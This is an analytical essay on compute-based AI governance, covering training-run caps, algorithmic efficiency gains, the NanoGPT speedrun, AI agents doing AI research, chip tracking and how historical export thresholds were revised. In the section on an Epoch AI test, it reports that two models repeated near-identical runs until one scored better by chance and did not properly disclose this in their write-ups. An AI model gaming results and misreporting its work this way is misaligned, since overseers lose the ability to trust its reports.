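This calculation is optimistic for supporters of a run cap because it assumes that nobody makes another advance comparable to the transformer. The transformer was already several times better than the LSTM in the smallest experiments, so a cap would not have prevented its invention or hidden its advantage, although it would have reduced the eventual gain. MIRI's ceiling is also about 77 times the 2023 scale used in the calculation, so developers under it would keep every gain the paper describes.

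Small experiments could, however, cause researchers to overlook other methods. When Sanderson and colleagues tested innovations on two sizes of a small model, those they had classed as compute-dependent made the smaller model worse and gave the larger one roughly no net gain. A team limited to models of these sizes would have had good reason to drop them. This is probably the best argument that a low cap would slow the discovery of new methods as well as limit their benefits. But Sanderson and colleagues also found that methods useful at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5, and they conclude that hardware restrictions may slow progress but cannot stop it.

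The MIT estimates depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured slopes would greatly change the result for 2023. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the efficiency gain Ho and colleagues inferred from historical models. The team did not test data or anything invented after 2023.

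### Two readings of scale dependence

Past progress at a fixed scale is an uncertain guide to what would happen under a cap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* starts from an earlier version of the MIT paper, which MIT FutureTech had extrapolated to 2025 compute levels. That version gave a total gain of 21,400-fold with growing compute, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10^18 FLOP.

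Forethought converts these into doubling times for efficiency of about 7 and 13 months. The second seems too short. An essay by one of the paper's authors, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, spreads the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which works out to 1.58 times a year, or a doubling every 18 months. By either estimate, nearly all of the gain comes from the transformer, so progress in most years was much slower than the average.

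One reading of this history is that researchers draw improvements from a single pool. More compute lets them run more experiments, but an innovation is equally easy to recognise and equally useful at any scale. If so, progress at a fixed scale should be about as fast as it was at that scale in the past, which is slower than the usual estimates.

On the other reading, each increase in compute makes new methods usable that work poorly or not at all with less. Past progress at 10^18 FLOP is then weak evidence of what researchers would find if compute stopped growing at 10^27, because they might not have explored the methods available at that scale. Progress at a fixed scale could be slower than in the past or much faster. Forethought leaves the question open, though it sees some reason to think that larger scales offer more room for improvement.

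The second reading is less alarming for MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP than for a cap near today's largest runs. Developers passed 10^24 FLOP years ago and have searched intensively through the methods available at that scale. Researchers have had much less time to explore what is possible with the compute used in today's largest runs.

Researchers also disagree about which methods depend on scale. The MIT team assigned the mixture-of-experts design a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites two papers that estimate gains of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20 FLOP, rising with scale in both cases. Both scales are well below MIRI's ceiling, so a scale-dependent method can still help under a low cap.

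Algorithmic progress also happens outside pre-training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may have produced the largest recent jump in ability. Forethought thinks it probably works better at scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, is close to an experiment on research under a hardware limit. Contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, and the shortest training time wins. They can change the architecture, the training procedure and the software. Each record comes with its code, so anyone can see where the gain came from.

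Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half, a factor of about 31. Much of this was catching up, because the early records mostly used methods other researchers had already published. From January 2025, when more of the ideas were original, the time fell by 57% in about 15 months, roughly a factor of 2 a year.

*measuring the dark energy of ai progress* reduces the effect of catching up by measuring from the original GPT-2 of 2019. Over the following seven years, the FLOP needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year with the data held constant. A rough allowance for better data raises this to 2.2, though the essay warns that this part is hard to interpret. Almost all the time saved in the speedrun came from using fewer operations, which is the kind of improvement that weakens a run cap. In the 10^27 example, MIRI's ceiling would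 last about 15 years at 1.6 times a year and about nine years at 2.2.

These rates are lower than the usual estimate of 3, which fits the finding that progress is slower at small scales. But they are still well above zero, and contestants achieved them on hardware that MIRI's draft would not monitor. Each record run now takes less than 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the ceiling. Two of the most successful contestants each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records, and one said that ideas, not compute, were the bottleneck.

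Some of the methods also work in much larger models. Developers have used Muon, a training method that came out of the speedrun, in large models such as Kimi K2. Other tricks help only at one scale, and the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, does not expect some of them to transfer. Contestants' methods produced slightly smaller gains when applied to a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The speedrun cannot show what would happen if every laboratory had only eight chips, because contestants could borrow ideas from researchers with far more hardware. Those borrowed ideas account for more of the 31-fold gain than the contestants' own.

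### AI agents as researchers

AI agents have begun to set records in the speedrun too. By spring 2026 the official history listed four by agents working with a human partner. All four were fairly modest improvements, but one agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed.

In May 2026, the company Prime Intellect let two agents work for two weeks on a version of the task that counts training steps instead of time. According to its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), they did about 10,000 runs and reduced the number of steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. This 2% gain took about 14,000 chip-hours on H200s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. At 40% utilisation, the average run took about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which is too small for any run cap under discussion to affect. A limit of 16 chips would have stretched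 the work from two weeks to about five.

Agents seem to depend on chips more than the human contestants do. In a test of six models in July 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most attempts. The best model achieved a confirmed speed-up of about 1.5%, and the two oldest found only random variation. The testers thought a better setup would have wasted fewer experiments. Still, if agents make ideas easy to produce, the supply of chips to test them could become the main constraint, and a holdings cap would then slow research more than we would expect from Barnett's historical data.

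#### Research inside OpenAI

Much of AI research is routine work around the experiments, and agents already do a good part of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's coding agents are speeding up its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and much worse at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25%).

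A success rate doesn't measure research speed, because the work that agents can't do may delay everything else. Suppose, generously, that agents did 46% of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before. Research would then go about 1.9 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.46)). A g of 3 would become 7.6, and in the 10^27 example MIRI's ceiling would last 3.4 years instead of 6.3.

Agents also use a lot of compute. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users among the researchers.

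#### Inventing a training method

Agents have been much less successful at complete research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a post-training method. Epoch judged their attempts against a real innovation that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about eight days on 16 chips.

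After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated almost identical runs until one scored better by chance, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the published method in their training data did better but did not match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas, not only finding them.

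This was a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that models have improved very quickly. So far, agents seem to speed up the search for small improvements more than they invent new methods. Small improvements can still shorten the time a limit remains effective, since a 2% gain every two weeks would compound to about a 1.7-fold gain over a year.

#### Which limits cover AI research

A cap on the size of training runs doesn't restrict research done by AI agents. The agents are already trained, so running them is inference rather than training, and their experiments can be far smaller than the cap. A company could fill its data centres with agents working on better training methods without ever starting a run that needs approval.

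Under a holdings cap, research agents and their experiments compete for chips with the company's customers and training runs. This would probably slow research at first, but the effect would fade as models needed less compute to run and the same chips could run more agents. The compute needed for each experiment falls more slowly, if at all, so experiments would increasingly determine the speed of research.

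### Restricting the research itself

Because caps on compute do little to stop research, MIRI's draft also restricts research directly. It bans work that would make training more efficient, lets officials decide which techniques developers may use, and provides for interviews with researchers to check that they comply. Barnett, and Sanderson and colleagues, start from different evidence but also conclude that compute limits need to be combined with some control over algorithmic research.

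A ban can be useful without stopping all research. It would have to slow research by about 63% to bring g down from 3 to 1.5, or by about 82% to bring it down from 10 to 1.5. Ending publication and disbanding the large research teams might achieve much of this slowdown, even if some people continued in secret.

The list of approved techniques takes effect later, when somebody tries to use a discovery in a run large enough to need approval. If officials never added a method, developers could lawfully use new discoveries only in runs below 10^22 FLOP. They would then have to cut the compute needed for a dangerous model by another factor of 100 before they could lawfully train it, which would take 4.2 more years at g = 3 and two at g = 10. In practice, officials would face constant pressure to approve methods that save money and seem harmless.

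#### What a ban would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Methods that make dangerous systems cheaper to train also make harmless ones cheaper, including the medical and scientific models the draft would allow. Several refinements in the MIT experiments save little compute but make training more stable and reliable, which could matter for safety as well as cost.

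It would also be hard to define which research to ban. One of Barnett's 36 innovations, warp specialisation, comes from a 2014 paper on programming graphics chips. Another, byte-pair encoding, is an old data-compression technique that researchers adapted in 2015 to translate rare words. A ban broad enough to cover such work in advance would include much of ordinary computer science, while a narrower one would miss some ideas that developers later adopt.

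The case for accepting these drawbacks depends partly on how much algorithmic progress relies on growing compute. Forethought points out that MIRI bases the need for a research ban on the estimate that the compute required for a given capability falls threefold each year. If most of that fall came from growing compute, a cap on the size of training runs would last longer by itself, and a ban would be less necessary.

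In plans that let compute grow while holding back research, scale dependence instead makes the research harder to hold back. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, a plan in which the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. At that scale, the best methods might become too obvious to miss. If a well-built transformer were 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, a badly built one might still be 100 times as efficient, and researchers would notice either. A research ban is therefore easiest to maintain alongside a low cap on run size, but it is also least necessary then.

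#### Checking that researchers comply

Inspectors can find a large training run by its chips and its electricity use, but research is much harder to detect. The transformer's inventors needed eight chips that are now obsolete, and speedrun contestants often develop their ideas on a single H100. A finished method may fit into a few pages of text or code, which a researcher can memorise or send abroad. Interviews are therefore worth adding to inspections, although they work only if some of the people involved tell the truth.

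Barnett's list gives some idea of whom inspectors would have to interview. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations and universities produced the other seven, so monitoring the main industrial laboratories would cover most of this work. But the researchers came from seven countries, including Canada, Germany and Singapore, so an agreement between only the United States and China would leave many of them free to continue.

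AI agents would make interviews less useful, because a project that once needed a team might need one person and a few dozen chips. Agents leave records of their work, which inspectors could search in monitored data centres, but not on the clusters of 16 or fewer H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored.

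## How low a limit can go before it cannot be enforced

Lowering a limit restores its safety margin only while inspectors can still find the smaller groups of chips that could break it. Once they can't, the limit restrains only those who comply voluntarily. The lowest enforceable limit therefore depends on how large a facility can be without inspectors noticing it, and on how much computation a facility of that size can do.

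### How facility size affects detection

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: finding undeclared chips, tracking newly made chips, and stopping owners from misusing declared ones. Only the first becomes much harder as a violation requires less hardware. Facilities with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, mainly from satellite images, if nobody tries to hide them. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container.

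Lowering the limit also increases the number of places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about the power that 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone draw similar amounts of power. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 "challenge inspections" of suspected sites in each country per year. That is enough to follow up strong suspicions but far too few to search this many sites. The United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory.

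The table combines the two papers' judgements about detection with the draft's timetable for registering chips. The running times assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Finding an undeclared facility | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2.8 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | Mostly possible | Day 1 |
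| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Uncertain | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 16 kW | 2 years | Very difficult | Year 2 |
| 1 | 1 kW | 32 years | Not attempted | Never |

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single open-source analysis. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested an automated classifier on satellite images, and the classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show where between about 3,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents the method stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten add that inspectors might find smaller facilities with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows of.

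Deliberate concealment raises the lowest limit that can be enforced. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Why tracking chips works better than searching for buildings

The other two tasks depend much less on size. Once owners declare their chips, inspectors can monitor each one and have the power cut off if monitoring fails. Enforcement costs more as smaller owners become able to break the rules, but the method still works. New chips come from a few factories, so inspectors can follow them from there, and governments could halt production as a last resort. If older manufacturing methods eventually became good enough, a state might build a secret chip factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it would still be easier to find than the data centres inspectors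 would be looking for by then.

If tracking works from the first day, no new chips can go missing, and inspectors only have to search for chips that disappeared earlier. There may be many of these. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000.

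US export controls included no way to track chips after they were sold, so smuggling on this scale is not a fair test of treaty verification. The Chinese authorities may also know where many of the chips are. But one side would still be unable to account for hundreds of thousands of chips when an agreement began.

This problem grows the longer governments wait to track chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Suppose that about 5% of it remains untracked, or roughly a million of the 20.2 million chips. If the stock triples every year and the untracked share stays the same, untracked compute also triples. With algorithmic progress of threefold a year (g = 3), its effective compute grows ninefold a year. Once tracking begins, the untracked stock shrinks as chips fail, but probably too slowly to help much. If a fifth of the untracked chips failed each year,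 their effective compute would still grow 2.4-fold a year at g = 3.

### The threshold of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues set the largest unmonitored cluster at 16 H100-equivalents to fit their limits on training runs. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, such a cluster takes 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where developers start to need approval, and two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore skip approval for a small run, but a forbidden run would be very slow.

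The threshold also exempts most hobbyists, since few individuals own 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues concede that enforcing it is "likely to be challenging", and say they chose it partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce. But they think it might have to fall to 8 H100s. That would double both running times, to about 15 days and four years, but would offset only one halving of the compute needed, or 7.6 months of progress at g = 3.

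The cluster threshold and the ceiling on training runs have to fall together. If officials lowered only the ceiling, to 10^23 FLOP, 16 H100s could reach it in 73 days. To keep the two-year delay, officials would also have to lower the cluster threshold to 1.6 H100-equivalents.

Once officials have to start lowering the ceiling to keep up with better methods, the cluster threshold would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to one in 2.5 years at g = 3, 1.2 years at g = 10, and eight months at g = 60. If restrictions on research held g to 1.5, it would take almost seven years. The draft's timetable never requires owners to register single chips, so the plan includes no further reduction after that.

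Even the current threshold would take time to enforce. The treaty text gives states 120 days to find all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and move them into declared facilities. An appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, which seems more realistic. Most chips are in large data centres, so states would cover most of them in the first ten days. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

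### How soon a forbidden run becomes too small to find

The leading AI systems now have more than 100,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Suppose that a dangerous training run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the length of the run stays the same, the time until it needs only n H100-equivalents is

t = ln(100,000/n) / ln(g)

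| H100-equivalents needed | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 16 | 8.0 years | 3.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 1 | 10.5 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

At g = 10, a run that now needs one of the world's largest computing facilities would in one year need a facility only about as large as the smallest that satellites can find, and in two years one well below that size.

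Better chips could bring these dates forward. Scher and Thiergart report that chip performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. If inspectors can find only facilities above 10 megawatts, the largest facility they might miss grows from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 16,000 after a year and 26,000 after two. Such a facility could then do the dangerous run after 1.5 years at g = 3, ten months at g = 10 or six months at g = 60. This assumes that the facility's operators can get new chips, which production tracking is meant to prevent. The draft treaty would also ban research into more efficient chips, partly because they make data centres easier to conceal.

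The dates could also be later. Much past progress depended on larger training runs, so g may fall as runs shrink. If g were 1.6 times a year, as in the NanoGPT speedrun with the data held constant, the run would need 10,000 H100-equivalents after about five years and only one after 24.

#### The lowest cap that inspectors can enforce

A run cap needs to be higher than what a hidden facility could do, or else inspectors can't be confident that nobody is exceeding it. The lowest enforceable cap is therefore

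C_min = S_hidden × u × T

where S_hidden is the combined speed of the largest facility that inspectors might miss. If that facility has 10,000 H100-equivalents, C_min is about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP for a 90-day run. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about a thirtieth of this, so satellites alone could not enforce it. It depends on inspectors knowing where nearly all the chips are.

If the dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, officials who relied on satellites could keep lowering the cap until the compute needed reached 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That would take 3.2 years at g = 3, 1.5 years at g = 10 and ten months at g = 60. If chip tracking prevented anyone from hiding more than 16 H100-equivalents, C_min would fall to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The cap could then work for 9 years at g = 3, 4.3 years at g = 10 and 2.4 years at g = 60. Better tracking therefore gains more time than any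 plausible reduction in the cap alone, because it determines how far officials can lower the cap.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the most important tools for a treaty, such as tamper-resistant meters that count FLOP on each chip, would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. If the compute needed for a given run falls threefold each year (g = 3), a run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 140 in six years and 15 in eight, when it would fit in a cluster that MIRI's proposal leaves unmonitored. Until the tools exist, inspectors would have to be on site.

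### *The Closing Window* and the point of no return

Barnett asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to do so. Efficiency gains threaten this ability by allowing dangerous models to be trained within the legal limit and by making dangerous training runs small enough for unmonitored clusters.

If algorithmic progress continues, it would eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably be infeasible by then. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about chip tracking, but their conclusions cover only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

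Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose control and rates how reversible each is. He considers losing track of existing chips difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. This seems right, since a government can sometimes recover hidden chips but cannot make researchers everywhere forget a method.

He also argues that there is no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and a model's abilities are unknown until someone trains it. Governments might learn only afterward that they had waited too long, so he advises them to act early.

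This claim is too strong if progress is steady. Officials can test how small a facility their inspectors can find, and they can roughly estimate g. Scher and colleagues, who include Barnett, write that a steady threefold improvement each year would give "plenty of warning signs". They would also use the monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP for warning. If models trained in that range became more capable, officials would know that methods were improving and could lower the limits.

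Registering every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents takes two years under the draft's timetable, and in that time the hardware needed for a dangerous run falls by a factor of g². The latest safe time to start registration is therefore when such a run still needs 16 × g² H100-equivalents. This is 144 at g = 3, 1,600 at g = 10 and 57,600 at g = 60.

But the warning might not be much use, because these numbers differ by a factor of 400 and officials would not know which one applied. If g were 60, they would have to start while the run still needed a data centre too large to miss, when the problem would hardly look urgent. They would also have to know how much compute the dangerous capability needs. If their estimate were ten times too high, the deadline would come 2.1 years sooner than they expected at g = 3, or a year sooner at g = 10.

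Sudden progress is harder to prepare for. An invention that saved as much compute as the transformer, a factor of 7.2, would cut the hardware needed for a run from 72,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000. Scher and colleagues accept that such an invention could come with little warning. The monitored runs might not reveal it either, because they may use only approved techniques. A secret project could have a much better method while the models officials were testing improved slowly.

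Barnett's advice to act early holds even if there is some warning, because finding and registering chips takes years and a government can abandon the register if it turns out to be unnecessary. The case for an early ban on large training runs is weaker, because a ban would cost far more while it lasted.

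## How governments have revised computing thresholds in law

Between 1992 and 2006, the United States repeatedly raised the speed above which companies needed a licence to export a computer, because ordinary computers kept becoming as fast as the ones it wanted to control. The thresholds in AI laws are much newer and apply to training runs, but the officials in charge of them also have to decide when a number is out of date and whether to raise or lower it.

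### Export limits on supercomputers

Supercomputers can help a state design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. The United States and Japan, the two main manufacturers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales to other countries. By 1992, American exporters needed a licence for any computer with a speed of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) or more.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department office that ran the controls, sets out how to calculate this speed. The exporter calculated each processor's speed, adjusted it for the length of the numbers the processor handled, and combined the results for all the processors in the machine. The limit applied to each computer sold and did not cap how many computers a buyer could own.

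The table shows how the limit changed. The figures from 1996 onward are for "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. They come from the government's documents and a Congressional Research Service history, McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

| Date announced or published | Licence threshold | Main reason for the change |
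|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | New agreement with Japan |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers | Officials expected 7,000-MTOPS computers to be widely available within two years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Manufacturers were selling millions of servers and workstations |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | Industry forecasts of mass-market processors |
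| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | A 26,000-MTOPS computer was due in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Better technology and more foreign supply |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Widespread availability |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | Chinese groups of linked ordinary computers had become very fast |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The increases were uneven, with a twelvefold rise in the 18 months to January 2001. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a typical new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Exporting a computer that fast to China would have required a licence in 1996.

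### Were the old limits really unenforceable?

In 1994, American officials wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500. From 1996 onwards, the main argument for revising the limits was that the old ones had become impossible to enforce. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) describes an attempt to choose limits that would last 18 to 24 months. Officials forecast that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be on sale everywhere and found that those of 10,000 MTOPS or more had many strategic uses, so there seemed to be room for a limit between the two.

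The forecast came from a Stanford University study that the government had commissioned. In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the study had no empirical evidence for its claim that slower computers were "uncontrollable". American companies dominated the world market, and their main competitors were in Japan and Germany, which had similar controls. GAO concluded that countries such as China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers without restrictions.

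The study defined controllability by comparing the difficulty of tracking computers with what government and industry were willing to spend on it. By that definition, a limit can become unenforceable without any change in technology if nobody wants to pay for enforcement. The study described the costs as no longer tolerable but did not estimate them. Companies also had a strong commercial interest in higher limits. After the 1996 change, the number of export licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, although GAO cautioned that other factors might have contributed.

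By 2000, the argument was much stronger, because buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. The knowledge needed to build them was available in countries such as China and India, though operating a cluster was harder than building one. Raising the limit could not solve this problem, because any limit high enough to exempt ordinary computers also exempted the parts of a cluster.

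Officials based the limit on what manufacturers were about to sell. They expected an eight-processor computer with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they chose 28,000, only 8% higher. A limit chosen this way was bound to go out of date quickly, and this one lasted less than five months. The Arms Control Association reported that the White House had already planned to review the limits every six months.

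Each increase also gave up some protection, because the military uses did not need more computing power as faster computers came on sale. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on computers between 20,000 and 28,000. The president's report to Congress on the August 2000 increase mentioned only 22 applications and did not assess how their spread would affect American security.

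Congress had required such reports in a defence law for 1998, which also made exporters notify the government of certain sales to tier 3 countries. At first, an increase in the notification level could take effect only six months after the president had justified it to Congress, which later cut the wait to 60 days. The procedure slowed increases but did little to improve the president's justifications for them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again found that the president had not adequately justified an increase, this time to 190,000 MTOPS.

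Some limits did not rise. The United States kept a threshold of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 processor from the 1980s, for countries it accused of supporting terrorism. It wanted to sell them almost no computers, so it had little reason to update the number. Officials also forgot to update a 500-MTOPS level in a rule on processing licence applications, while they raised the main limit several times.

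#### Why the unit changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the government stopped using MTOPS. Cheap processors had become very good at calculations with short numbers, which are more useful for sound and video than for scientific work. Because the old formula counted these calculations, it could overstate a machine's performance on scientific work by a factor of two. It also didn't distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, whose specialised processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers.

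The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits:

APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

where V is the combined speed of a computer's vector processors and N that of its other processors, both in trillions of FLOP/s. The result is in weighted teraflops. A limit of 0.75 therefore allowed about 0.83 trillion FLOP/s from vector processors or 2.5 trillion from ordinary ones.

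This let officials loosen the controls on ordinary clusters, which China could already build, while keeping stricter ones on specialised machines. But the weights were approximate, and the formula was designed for scientific computing. It would be a poor measure of chips for training AI, because training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Drafters of a compute limit need to know which calculations matter for the danger they are addressing, and may have to change the unit when those calculations change.

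#### How far the comparison applies to AI

The American record partly supports the claim that technical progress led a government to loosen a limit it could no longer enforce. The claim fits the years from 2000 onwards better than 1996, when the evidence was weak and officials also wanted to help exporters. In 2000 and 2001, officials raised the limit further than keeping pace with desktop computers required, because they were also trying to keep up with larger machines built from the same parts.

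The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) reports that export controls on the most advanced computers worked as long as a few companies made them in small numbers, while controls on mass-market machines were difficult to enforce. Today's AI chips come from a few factories, which makes them easier to track than the processors of 2000. But those factories make millions of them, and efficiency gains may eventually allow dangerous training runs on consumer hardware. A ban on such runs would then be difficult to enforce for the same reason as the old controls on mass-market machines.

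Faster hardware raised the lowest export limit that officials could enforce, but it did not by itself reduce the computing speed that a given military application needed. With AI, however, better methods also reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability. If officials raised the cap on compute per run because small violations had become hard to find, they would be loosening it when protection required a lower one.

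### The EU's power to change its threshold

The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law under powers granted by that law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend this period by another three.

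Six months is quick for legislation, but methods improve in that time, reducing the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.7 at g = 3 and 3.2 at g = 10. The Commission also needs time to gather evidence and write the amendment.

The European Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold in the EU AI Act (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP when the duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk began to apply in August 2025.

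The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its abilities, number of users and other criteria. This is a useful safeguard against efficiency gains, because officials can add one unusually capable small model without also regulating hundreds of harmless ones. But they have to learn about the model first, and its developer has no automatic duty to notify them if it is below the threshold.

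The EU total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, so a developer that uses more compute in these stages can cross the threshold even if its pre-training run stays the same size. This partly compensates for the shift of compute away from pre-training, but not for methods that reduce the total.

### The 10^26 FLOP threshold in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its initial reporting threshold at 10^26 operations and required the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold was a sensible way to address a specialised risk without covering every general-purpose model of that size.

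When the order came out in October 2023, the main threshold was higher than the training compute of any known model. According to Kumar and Manning, the largest model released that year was Google's Gemini Ultra, which used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. By April 2025, an estimated two publicly available models had passed 10^26 FLOP. President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025, before the department changed the threshold.

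The AI Diffusion Framework, the export rule from January 2025, used the same figure to decide which models to control. It also let officials adjust the threshold, but the government rescinded this rule too. Neither federal threshold lasted long enough to show whether officials would have kept it up to date.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027, but the governor vetoed it. The bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum training cost of $100 million. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, it also treated any fine-tuning run above 3 × 10^25 operations as creating a new model.

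SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major modifications by the developer. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company could be exempt from them even if its model were unusually efficient and dangerous.

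The law requires the California Department of Technology to review these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These requirements favour raw FLOP over effective compute. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can enact them.

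The deadline for the first review under SB 53 is about 15 months after the bill was signed. In that time, the compute needed to train a model of the same capability falls from 10^26 FLOP to about 2.5 × 10^25 at g = 3 and 5.6 × 10^24 at g = 10. Annual reviews are therefore frequent enough for the state to notice the change, but it would also need to act promptly.

### Why a reporting threshold can be both too high and too low

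Better training methods are a reason to lower a reporting threshold, because developers can use less compute to match the capabilities of models that were once above it. But training budgets also grow, which brings more models over the threshold than regulators may be able to supervise and is a reason to raise it. Both can happen at once, so a threshold can miss models it was meant to cover while still covering more than the regulator's staff can handle.

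Kumar and Manning estimate how quickly the number of models above each threshold will grow. They first project the total compute available for AI, which they expect to increase about 4.1-fold a year. They assume 40% of it will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically used about 90% of the training compute.

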